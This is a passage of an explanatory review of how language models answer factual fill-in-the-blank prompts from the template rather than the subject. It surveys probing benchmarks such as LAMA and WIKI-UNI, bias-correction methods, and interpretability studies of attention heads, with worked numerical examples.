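# When language models answer factual prompts from the template instead of the subject

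## What it means to answer from the template

A language model is a program that predicts text. Researchers often test what facts it has stored by giving it an unfinished sentence, such as "Marie Curie was born in". The subject, Marie Curie, is the entity the question is about. The rest is a template, "[X] was born in", where any other name could replace [X]. To answer "Warsaw", the model needs both the template, which indicates that the answer is a birthplace, and the subject, which identifies whose birthplace it is.

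Template reliance means predicting the answer mainly from the template, so that changing the subject changes the prediction little. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions prompt-biased, and *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the term prompt bias. The latter gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because that city so often follows "was born in" in the training data. A model can often do fairly well with very little use of the subject. If a large share of the people in its training text come from London, "London" is a reasonable guess whoever the subject is.

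### Tokens, loss and layers

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. BERT, the Google model used in many of the early studies, splits "Jean Marais" into three tokens, as *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) shows. Given the text so far, a model such as GPT-2 assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. BERT instead fills in a blank, which can be anywhere in the sentence. When the blank is at the end, the two tasks are nearly the same.

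Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The root of the problem is that the loss depends only on p, so a high probability for "London" gives the same low loss whether the model has stored something about this particular person or only something about the template.

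Most current models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in them. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how the two are thought to combine in recall. In this account, attention first gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. MLP layers then look up what the weights store about that name, and a later attention layer picks out the item the template requires and makes it available for the prediction. To study how this process develops, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

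In nearly all of this work, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The papers usually call the answer the "object". The relation is the kind of fact, and a template is one way of wording it, so a relation can have several templates. For example, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) words the relation "mother" both as "The mother of [X] is" and as "Who is the mother of [X]".

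### The swap test

A single correct answer doesn't show whether a model relied on the subject or the template. To find out, one has to change the subject while keeping the template, then restore the original subject and use a template that calls for a different fact. If a model gives London for Adam Doe, his neighbour and a stranger in another country, but changes its answer when "was born in" becomes "died in", it is relying on the template.

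Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, come closest to defining this. They reason that if a model predicts whatever answer most often accompanies a template, it is likely to make the same prediction when the subject changes. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model predicts whatever most often accompanies the subject. Such a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago", ignoring the word "born", and its prediction stays the same when the template changes.

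The replacement template should call for the same type of answer as the original. If "[X] works in the field of" replaces "[X] was born in", even a model that understands very little will change its answer from a city to a profession, because models are good at predicting what type of answer a sentence needs. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations, which keep the type of answer but change the question. For example, they pair "X worked for Y" with "X acquired Y", where Y is a company in both but rarely the same one.

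A single swap of subjects also proves little, since two people can easily come from the same city. Testing for template reliance takes many subjects, and it helps to compare the probabilities as well as the top answer, because a new name might lower London's probability from 60% to 35% and still leave it in first place. Template reliance is a matter of degree. One way to measure it is subject information, which is the mutual information (in nats) between the subject and the model's answer within one template. It is zero when the answers don't depend on the subject.

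An easier version of the test removes the subject instead of replacing it with another. Cao and colleagues blank out the name along with the answer and read the probabilities at the answer's position. Saynova and colleagues put "He", "She" or "It" in the subject's place. Both methods give a template-only distribution. If the model's ordinary predictions closely resemble it, the subjects have little effect on them. A pronoun isn't perfectly neutral ("He" implies a man, for example), so these distributions are approximations.

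Changing the wording can also expose a different failure, in which the model uses the subject but can retrieve the fact only from prompts phrased like its training sentences. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) taught a model the capitals of invented countries. The model completed "The capital of [X] is" correctly for 99.5% of them and the list-style "Capital of [X]:" for none. Its answers to the first prompt change with the country, so this is not template reliance.

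### A hundred birthplaces

Suppose we fill the slot in "[X] was born in" with the names of 100 people, of whom 40 were born in London, 30 in Paris, 20 in Rome and 10 in Madrid. A subject-blind predictor is an ideal predictor that is given these four exact proportions and no information about any individual.

Its score depends on how it turns proportions into answers. If it always gives its top answer, it produces London a hundred times and gets 40 right. If it draws its answers at random in the true proportions, it picks London 40% of the time and is right on 40% of those occasions, and likewise for the other cities, so its expected accuracy is

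0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

Sampling lowers accuracy by ten points. It also makes the predictor appear to have more information than it does, because its answers are now about as varied as the true ones.

The loss is where the subject-blind predictor matters most. If it gives London a probability of 0.4, Paris 0.3 and so on, its average loss is the entropy of the answers:

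−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats.

No predictor that ignores the subject can have an average loss below this entropy. Any other fixed set of probabilities adds a positive penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the probabilities depart from the true proportions. Equal quarters for the four cities give a loss of 1.39 nats. Putting 97% on London and 1% on each of the others gives 2.78, even though London is still the top answer and accuracy is still 40%. Training to minimise this loss therefore moves a model that ignores the subject towards the true proportions, and the model answers London every time only when its single most likely answer is always chosen.

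A model needs some information about the subject to get its loss below 1.28 nats. Zucchet and colleagues use this entropy as the "no knowledge baseline" for models they train on synthetic biographies, and they treat any lower loss as evidence that a model has learned something about specific individuals. A model that gave every person's true birthplace a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so information about the subject can reduce the loss by at most 1.28 nats in this example.

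Accuracy is harder to interpret than loss because real models mix recall with guessing. Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of 50 of the 100 people, spread over the four cities in the same proportions, and answers London for the rest. It gets 50 right from memory and another 20 by guessing London. Its benchmark accuracy would be 70%, with no indication of how many correct answers were recalled and how many were guessed.

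### Three routes to a right answer

A model can make a correct prediction by giving the default answer for a relation, and for some relations that answer is often correct. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) expresses this as the class prior P(o | r), the probability of an answer o given only the relation r. In the data the paper examined, French was the answer to 60% of the questions about someone's native language, and Antarctica was the answer to 72% of those for the relation "continent".

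A model can also guess an answer from the form of the subject's name. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer suggests that BERT may have guessed the first from "Jean", a typical French name. Product names can make guessing even easier. Zhong and colleagues found that always predicting the most common manufacturer was right 8.9% of the time, while a simple word-counting classifier with access to the product's name reached 62.0%, largely because product names often include the manufacturer's name, as in "Chevrolet Impala".

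A model that guesses from names isn't relying on the template, because a new name changes the guess. But it can get a loss below the entropy baseline without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 30 of the 100 people have French-looking names, and 24 of those 30 were born in Paris and the other six in London. A predictor that knows how birthplaces divide within each group, but nothing about any one person, would answer Paris for the 30 and London for the other 70. It would get 58 right, and its best loss would fall to 0.99 nats. Zucchet and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing their people, so that no fact in a biography follows from another. With real people, a loss below the baseline shows only that the model is using the subject somehow.

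The remaining route, recall of the individual fact, is the hardest to establish because the evidence consists mostly of ruling out the others. Saynova and colleagues try to sort predictions by route. For answers that come from the template or the name, they use invented subjects, about whom there is nothing to recall. GPT-2 XL completed "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", which they attribute to the template, and "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", which they attribute to the name. They count a prediction as recall only if it is correct, is stable across at least five wordings, concerns a subject with enough Wikipedia traffic that the model could plausibly have memorised the fact, and triggers none of their filters for template, name or word overlap. The completion of "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore" meets these criteria.

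Saynova and colleagues then applied their filters to 1,209 facts from CounterFact. Researchers had often used this dataset to study recall inside GPT-2 XL, assuming that the model remembered any fact it got right. For 510 of the facts, the answer may have come from a shortcut: 335 from the template, 155 from the name and 20 from either. The template filter flags any answer that is among the ten most likely completions when a pronoun replaces the subject, so the 335 could include a fact about a Londoner that the model does remember. They also found dubious cases that their filters missed. The count is therefore good evidence that correct answers come from both recall and shortcuts, but weaker evidence of how many come from each.

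### When using the template is a shortcut

A model is right to use the template, because without it the model couldn't tell whether a question about Marie Curie calls for a city, a year or a field of science. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and suppose, for simplicity, that each city is one token. Spreading probability evenly over all the tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Knowing that "[X] was born in" is followed by one of four cities, and how often each occurs, reduces the loss to 1.28 nats. The template therefore accounts for most of the possible reduction in loss.

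Experiments on trained models suggest that determining the type of answer is a normal step in correct recall. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one prompt with the corresponding part from another. For example, Agarwal inserted the state from the final token of a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt asking for the capital of France. At the best middle layer of each of four models, the output was the language of the original country (French) in 79% to 86% of cases, and the answer to the inserted prompt (Japanese) in at most 11%. By that layer, the state at the final token already encoded the kind of fact to retrieve, but not yet the country.

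The problem arises when the template narrows the answer to a type and nothing narrows it further. Cao and colleagues found something similar when they gave BERT an example before the question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the prompt about Steve Jobs. Accuracy rose, mainly because BERT became better at producing an answer of the right type. Among candidates of that type, the correct one moved up or down the ranking more or less at random, so the subject had added little.

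Whether a default answer counts as a shortcut depends on whether the model had the chance to learn the fact. Elazar and colleagues accept that a good model should make an educated guess when a fact is missing from its training data, and Rome is a sensible guess for the birthplace of an unknown person with an Italian name. They object to the same guess about someone whose birthplace was in the training data. London may be the best possible guess for Adam Doe, but a model that gives it for Marie Curie has failed either to store the fact or to use it.

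## From 2019: probing studies find that prompts predict answers without the subject

Research on template reliance grew out of LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. The part that later studies use most contains up to 1,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, for each of 41 relations. Each relation has one hand-written template, such as "[X] was born in ___", and every answer is a single token. The tester fills in a subject and checks whether the model's most probable token matches the answer in the database.

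LAMA comes with no training examples, and researchers at first tested models on it without further training, so a correct answer looked like a fact the model had stored. Petroni and colleagues described accuracy as a lower bound on stored knowledge, since a model might also have stored facts that a poorly worded template failed to bring out.

That reading encouraged researchers to look for better prompts. Zhong and colleagues compared several kinds on BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models. It answered 31.1% of LAMA correctly with hand-written templates and 34.1% with LPAQA, a collection of mined and paraphrased templates. Accuracy rose to 42.2% with AutoPrompt, which searches for the string of tokens that makes the right answers most probable, and to 48.6% with Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the template with tuned vectors. If accuracy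 is a lower bound on the number of facts a model has stored, BERT-base had stored at least 50% more than the hand-written templates suggested.

But these methods need example facts to tune on, about 1,000 per relation for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. Even though none of the examples is in LAMA, a thousand birthplaces are enough to show which cities are common. Keeping LAMA's facts out of the examples had seemed a sufficient safeguard because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's.

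### Scoring well without a language model

Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple predictors to the tuning examples. The majority baseline ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. It got 17.3% of LAMA right. Naive Bayes, the word-counting classifier that did so well on manufacturers, combines how common each answer is with the words in the subject's name. It got 24.6%, not far below BERT-base with hand-written templates.

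Both scores depend heavily on the relation. For the two relations about capitals, where nearly every subject has its own answer, the majority baseline got 0.2% and naive Bayes 0.3%. For relations where many subjects share an answer, such as birthplace, the averages were 23.2% and 28.6%. For relations where a subject can have several answers, such as shared borders, they were 11.0% and 21.8%. The gap was widest for "member of", where the majority baseline got 2.2% and naive Bayes 59.6%. Naive Bayes seems to have learned to answer "FIFA" for any subject with "football" in its name.

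This shows that many answers can be predicted from the tuning examples, but not that tuned prompts predict them this way. To check, Zhong and colleagues tuned OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT-base with random weights. This model has stored no facts, so any correct answers must come from the tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the relations.

| Relation | Hand-written template, trained BERT | OptiPrompt, trained BERT | OptiPrompt, random weights |
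|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Genre | 0.8 | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 86.8 | 60.1 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.3 | 8.9 |
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |

Nearly all the correct answers in the last column are the relation's most common answer. In the first three rows, tuning greatly raised the score, and a model with no knowledge reached most of that higher score. In the last two rows, a default answer is of little use, and tuning didn't help.

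The prompts can look like nonsense. For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt produced a string containing "explorers voting municipal", and with this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. With "[X] has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" at the end raised this to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the subjects were bishops.

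Zhong and colleagues also split LAMA into "easy" facts, which naive Bayes or a randomly initialized BERT could predict after training on the examples, and "hard" facts, which neither could. Replacing hand-written templates with AutoPrompt raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 points on the hard ones, so most of the improvement was on facts that could be predicted from the training examples. Still, BERT-base got 24.3% of the hard facts right with hand-written templates and 33.0% with OptiPrompt. Some of these correct answers may follow patterns that the two models missed, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

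### Taking the subject away

Cao and colleagues questioned the hand-written templates too. They blanked out the subject and looked at the distribution of answers BERT-large gave from the template alone. To see how far this distribution determined BERT's ordinary answers, they built WIKI-UNI, a test on which default answers would score very low.

They began with a random sample of up to 50,000 Wikidata facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations and counted how many facts had each answer. They then dropped every answer whose count was below the median, and kept only the median number of facts for each answer above it. Suppose a sample has 100 people from London, 40 from Paris, 10 from Rome, 5 from Madrid and 2 from Oslo. The median is 10, so the balanced set keeps 10 people each from London, Paris and Rome and nobody from Madrid or Oslo.

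A model that recalled every fact would spread its answers evenly over WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers in a relation account for an average of 7.8% of the facts there, but BERT-large's five most common predictions covered 52.2%. On LAMA, where the correct answers are concentrated, its five most common predictions covered 57.9%. BERT gave much the same mix of answers to two very different sets of questions, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

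The template-only distribution resembled this mix. Its correlation with BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were hand-written, mined or generated by AutoPrompt. Where the correlation was low, it was mainly because adding the subject helped BERT choose the right type of answer. Cao and colleagues call this process "guided guessing", in which the template supplies the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

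With a correlation of 0.6, the subject could still have a large effect on the answers. The correlation also compares overall mixes of answers, so it can't show how BERT arrived at any single one. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because WIKI-UNI includes more facts that BERT never saw. WIKI-UNI samples Wikidata directly, while LAMA's facts come from a collection matched to Wikipedia text, which BERT trained on. The concentration of the predictions is stronger evidence, because a lack of knowledge alone would explain wrong answers but not why so many of them are the same.

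Cao and colleagues also found that prompts scored better on LAMA when their template-only distribution was closer to LAMA's mix of answers. For example, on questions about where people worked, "[X] used to work in" got 11.0% right, while "[X] was born in" got 40.3% even though it asks about birthplace.

They interpret such improvements as overfitting to the test, which seems right for this case but not for all of them. For citizenship, accuracy rose from 0% with "[X] is [blank] citizen" to 43.6% with "[X] returned to". Part of that gain probably comes from fixing the grammar, since the blank in the first template almost has to be an adjective. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, BERT filled it with "Danish" for a Norwegian, but LAMA would have accepted only "Norway".

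### Internal states that group by template

The template also strongly affects the model's internal states. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations, in which the templates for each relation are paraphrases. They put many subjects into each template and recorded BERT's last-layer state at the blank. When they clustered these states, the groups mostly matched the templates rather than the subjects. Prompts for the same fact, such as "The capital of Wales is" and "Wales's capital," therefore tended to produce states in different groups, which would be unlikely if the states mainly represented the fact.

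The clustering by template was clearest for the relation "capital", even though BERT-large's answers for that relation are highly consistent across wordings. For nearly all the models, the degree of clustering had almost no correlation with consistency. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the distance between two states mostly reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer. A small part of the state could differ from subject to subject and still decide the prediction, so clustering by template doesn't by itself show that a model ignores the subject.

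Giving the same answer across different wordings isn't evidence that a model uses the subject either. A predictor that always gives the most common answer is 100% consistent, and it was right 23.1% of the time in their test. BERT-large was less consistent (61.1%) but right more often (48.1%).

### Does the training text cause the default answers?

These findings don't show where the defaults come from. An obvious possible source is the training text, in which some answers follow a template more often than others. The direct test would be to edit the text so that Paris follows "was born in" more often than London, train the model again, and see whether its answers change. That is very expensive, so Elazar and colleagues, in their 2022 study of data statistics, estimated the effect from existing models and their training text. Their method for estimating the influence of templates has four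 steps.

1. They searched Wikipedia and a large collection of books, the text on which BERT trained, and counted how often each answer occurs with each template, whatever the subject.
2. They drew a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities they assume to influence which others. It identifies what could produce a misleading association. Here the problem is whether the complete sentence occurs in the training text. If "Daria debuted on MTV" does, a model may simply have memorised it, and that shouldn't count as an effect of how often MTV follows "debuted on".
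3. They built matched pairs. Each pair has the same subject and template, once with the template's most frequent answer and once with the next most frequent. For "Daria debuted on", the two answers are MTV and BBC. They recorded whether the model's prediction matched each one.
4. They compared the two match rates separately for sentences that occur in the training text and sentences that don't, then averaged the results according to the size of each group.

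The last step uses the formula P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z. X is whether the answer is the template's most frequent one, Y is whether the model predicts it, and z is whether the full sentence is in the training text. The "do" means the formula estimates what would happen if someone set X directly.

Suppose 20% of the sentences occur in the text. For these, the model predicts the most frequent answer 50% of the time and the runner-up 30%. For the other 80%, the rates are 25% and 15%. The estimated effect is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 percentage points.

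The real figure was 12.4 points for BERT-base and 9.3 for BERT-large. The effect was largest, at 16.6, in a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that Elazar and colleagues trained. On this scale, a predictor that always gives the template's most frequent answer scores 100, and one that is always correct scores 0. Models with random weights scored between −3.5 and 3.6, so the 3.1 points for ALBERT-base, another relative of BERT, could be noise.

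The averages combine relations with very different effects. Across 25 BERT-base models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, the mean effect was about 50 points each for "member of" and "genre", but close to zero for "capital of" and "country of citizenship".

A related calculation measured how much predictions follow the answer that most often appears in the same sentence as the subject. This effect was 18.5 points in BERT-base, larger than the template's effect, but only 5.8 points in the retrained RoBERTa. So even similar models differ in which shortcut they use more.

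These estimates depend on the graph being correct. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an influence missing from it could bias the results, but they didn't test how sensitive the numbers are to such an omission. One plausible missing influence is the overall frequency of the answer. "London" may often follow "was born in" because it is a common word everywhere, and the adjustment for templates doesn't separate its overall frequency from its frequency after that template.

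### Subtracting the template's share

If a template pushes every prediction towards the same few answers, one remedy is to measure that bias and subtract it. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) run each prompt twice, once with the subject and once with a blank in its place. They subtract the second final-layer state from the first and have the model choose its answer from the difference. The model computes its logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) from this state by a simple linear step, so the result is nearly the same as subtracting one set of logits from the other.

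*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists BERT's logits for three companies, given a tuned prompt for the developer of the B-17 Flying Fortress, a bomber made by Boeing. The last row applies the subtraction to these logits.

| | Atari | Boeing | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the subject | 13.79 | 12.98 | 12.66 |
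| Logit with the subject masked | 11.85 | 7.07 | 11.85 |
| Difference | 1.94 | 5.91 | 0.81 |

Without correction, BERT answers Atari, even though the subject raised Boeing's logit by far the most. When the logits are converted into probabilities among these three companies, Boeing has 0.4% with the subject masked and 25% with it present. That increase wasn't enough to overcome the lead that the template gave Atari. After subtraction, Boeing ranks first by a wide margin.

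Xu and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of BERT and on RoBERTa-large, with four kinds of prompt. They let the models choose only among answers of the right type, so their scores are higher than those of Cao and colleagues. On WIKI-UNI, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.6 points for every combination of model and prompt. BERT-base with hand-written templates, for example, went from 20.0% to 24.2%. On LAMA, accuracy fell. For BERT-base, it fell by 4.7 points with hand-written templates and by 15.6 with OptiPrompt. BERT-base's LAMA accuracy had ranged from 37.1% to 49.7% across the four kinds of prompt, and with the method it ranged from 31.0% to 34.1%.

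Xu and colleagues regard the points lost on LAMA as undeserved. They are probably right about much of the loss, since it was largest for the prompts that relied most on common answers. But subtraction penalises a common answer whether the model guessed it or recalled it. If a model has a weak memory that someone was born in London, lowering London's score can turn a correct answer into an error.

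Another approach evens out the template-only distribution while tuning the prompt. Wang and colleagues first balanced the tuning examples by discarding some with the most common answers. This made the distribution more even, but accuracy on LAMA dropped from 49.4% to 48.8% because there were fewer examples to learn from. Their method, MeCoD, keeps all the examples and adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards an even spread over plausible answers when the subject is blank. The other moves the model's state at the answer position towards the correct answer and away from the defaults.

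Across two tuning methods and two models, MeCoD raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.0 points on LAMA and by 0.6 to 1.7 points on WIKI-UNI. The more even distribution may explain little of this gain. When Wang and colleagues removed the term that rewards evenness, the distribution became almost as uneven as it was originally, but accuracy on LAMA with BERT fell only from 50.4% to 50.3%.

### What a gain from correction shows

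Subtraction gives cleaner evidence about what a model contains. For a given template, Xu and colleagues subtract the same quantity whoever the subject is, so the correction can't add information about the subject. In one of their examples, BERT-base gave "Christian" as the religion of Albanians, but "Muslim" after the correction. Given the template with no subject, it had assigned "Christian" a probability of about 90%. Whatever favoured "Muslim" for Albanians in particular must have been in the model's state before the correction, but was outweighed by the template's bias toward "Christian".

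A wrong default answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has nothing stored about the subject. This reasoning is weaker for MeCoD, which tunes on new examples and could pick up patterns from them, as Zhong and colleagues showed for other tuned prompts. It also doesn't show whether the overridden subject information was a recalled fact or a guess from the form of a name, since either would remain after subtraction.

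BERT-base got 80% of WIKI-UNI wrong with hand-written templates, and subtracting the template's preference reduced this only to about 76%. Some of the errors occurred because that preference outweighed the model's information about the subject, but in most cases removing the preference didn't make the right answer rank first.

### From masked models to newer ones

Nearly all of these results come from masked language models such as BERT, which fill in blanks. Xu and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that predicts the next token. Subtraction raised its accuracy on WIKI-UNI from 27.5% to 31.9% with hand-written templates but lowered it on LAMA from 51.9% to 48.4%. So default answers also override subject information in at least one of the newer next-token models.

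*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a broader comparison of next-token models, but here "template" means the instruction wrapped around a multiple-choice question, such as "Please answer the following question". Liu and Chu combined 12 of these templates with 500 questions from each of four datasets, then used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question.

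Templates explained more than questions in nine of the 11 models: Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B, GPT-2 large, Qwen1.5 0.5B, 1.8B and 4B, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The exceptions were GPT-2 small and medium. All 11 models have at most about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

This doesn't mean that the nine models mostly ignore the question. Suppose one template gives the correct option a logit of 10 on the first question and 11 on the second, while another template gives it 4 and 5. The template then explains 97% of the variation. But if the second template lowers every option's logit by the same six points, the model chooses the same answers with both templates. Something like this could easily happen here, because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter more likely to come next, while others stop after the last option. To detect template reliance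 in factual prompts, a similar analysis would have to compare the logits of competing answers, such as London and Paris, as the subject changes.

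## Inside trained models: separate contributions from the template and the subject

Subtracting the template-only scores treats a prediction as the sum of a part from the template and a part from the subject. Research on the internals of next-token models suggests that this is close to how they produce an answer.

### The usual account of recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides the recall process outlined earlier into three steps. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers add facts about the company at the last token of its name. Information about the relation moves to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Later attention layers then pick out "Apple".

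"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a similar model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts that each model answered correctly. To find out when information reaches the final position, it stops that position from attending to certain tokens for several layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

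To examine the first step, they converted the state at the subject's last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject, and switching off early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in these scores, but in 68% of the prompts the output of at least one attention layer ranked it first. The three steps therefore describe most, but not all, of these predictions.

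### Tracing an answer to its sources

Activation patching, the method Agarwal used in the experiment on capitals and languages, takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, then runs the second prompt again with one internal state replaced by the corresponding state from the first run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state matters for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique.

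*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject instead of replacing it. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. This is a large part of the evidence that MLP layers look up facts. Zhang and Nanda found a peak two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject, so either noise exaggerates the effect or swapping subjects understates it. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't.

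Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. Each attention layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens independently of each other. Every head and every MLP layer adds a vector to the state at the final position. Because the step from that state to the logits is nearly linear, the logit for London is approximately a sum,

logit(London) ≈ c₁(London) + c₂(London) + c₃(London) + …,

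with one term for each component. A head's vector is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its term splits further into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the template's.

This method misses indirect effects, such as one head changing what a later head does. It can also attribute information from the subject to the template. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" comes after the name, so earlier layers may already have copied facts about Jordan to that position. Patching can check whether this copying happened.

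### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) applied direct logit attribution to Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts for ten relations. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, and it was usually the most probable.

For each relation, they averaged each head's contribution to the right answer over all the subjects. If the part from the subject's tokens was more than ten times the part from the template's tokens, they called it a subject head. If the template's part was more than ten times the subject's, they called it a relation head. They called the rest mixed heads. They acknowledge that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it separated subject heads from relation heads cleanly.

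Subject heads promote facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one. When the prompt was about Jordan's sport, the most important relation head gave soccer, tennis and football higher scores than basketball. It also promoted "violin", another thing people play. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position act mostly like relation heads.

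Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it. More than half came from components that hardly distinguish one subject from another. That share overstates their role in choosing the answer, because a relation head that raises every country's logit equally doesn't favour Italy over Spain.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution and measured the loss on the right answer. The table gives the results for five relations, calculated from the percentage changes they report.

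| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | 1.79 | 4.13 | 2.42 |
| Sport | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.41 | 3.03 |
| Capital city | 1.41 | 2.36 | 4.32 | 2.69 |
| Sports league | 1.58 | 4.27 | 3.12 | 4.52 |
| Main nutrient of a food | 1.60 | 4.65 | 1.77 | 2.71 |

Removing the relation heads is equivalent to lowering the right answer's typical probability from 60% to under 2% when the prompt asks for a landmark's country, but it makes little difference when the prompt asks for a food's main nutrient. Subject heads hardly matter when the prompt asks for a player's sport, probably because mixed heads carry most of the information about the player.

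To test whether the relation heads ignore the subject, Chughtai and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same template and copied the outputs of the top five relation heads from one to the other. If those outputs contained information about Michael Jordan, copying them into a prompt about Tom Brady should make "football" less likely. For the sport prompts, performance didn't fall on average. For the country prompts, the right answer didn't become less probable on average, though its lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly.

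In the larger Pythia-6.9B, however, one head promoted "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the template's tokens. When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player, so information about the player had been reaching it through the template's tokens. The tenfold criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that a head ignores the subject, especially in larger models.

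### How the contributions add up

Suppose the subject of "[X] was born in" is a painter who was born in Rome and worked in Paris. The numbers below are invented. The template's contributions to the four cities match the proportions of 40, 30, 20 and 10 in the earlier example of 100 birthplaces.

| | London | Paris | Rome | Madrid | painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the template | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
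| From the subject | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Rome, the right answer, has the highest total because it scores fairly well in both rows, and its probability among these five words is 72%. Either row alone would give a wrong answer, since London scores highest for the template and "painting", which is true of her but isn't a place, scores highest for the subject.

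If we remove the subject's row, London is the top answer with 40%, just as it would be for a subject-blind predictor. London is still the top answer if we only shrink the row to a fifth of its original size, with a total of 4.0 compared to 3.9 for both Paris and Rome. The model still has some information about the painter, so Rome is more likely than it would be for a stranger (29% instead of 20%).

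### The relation takes effect before the subject

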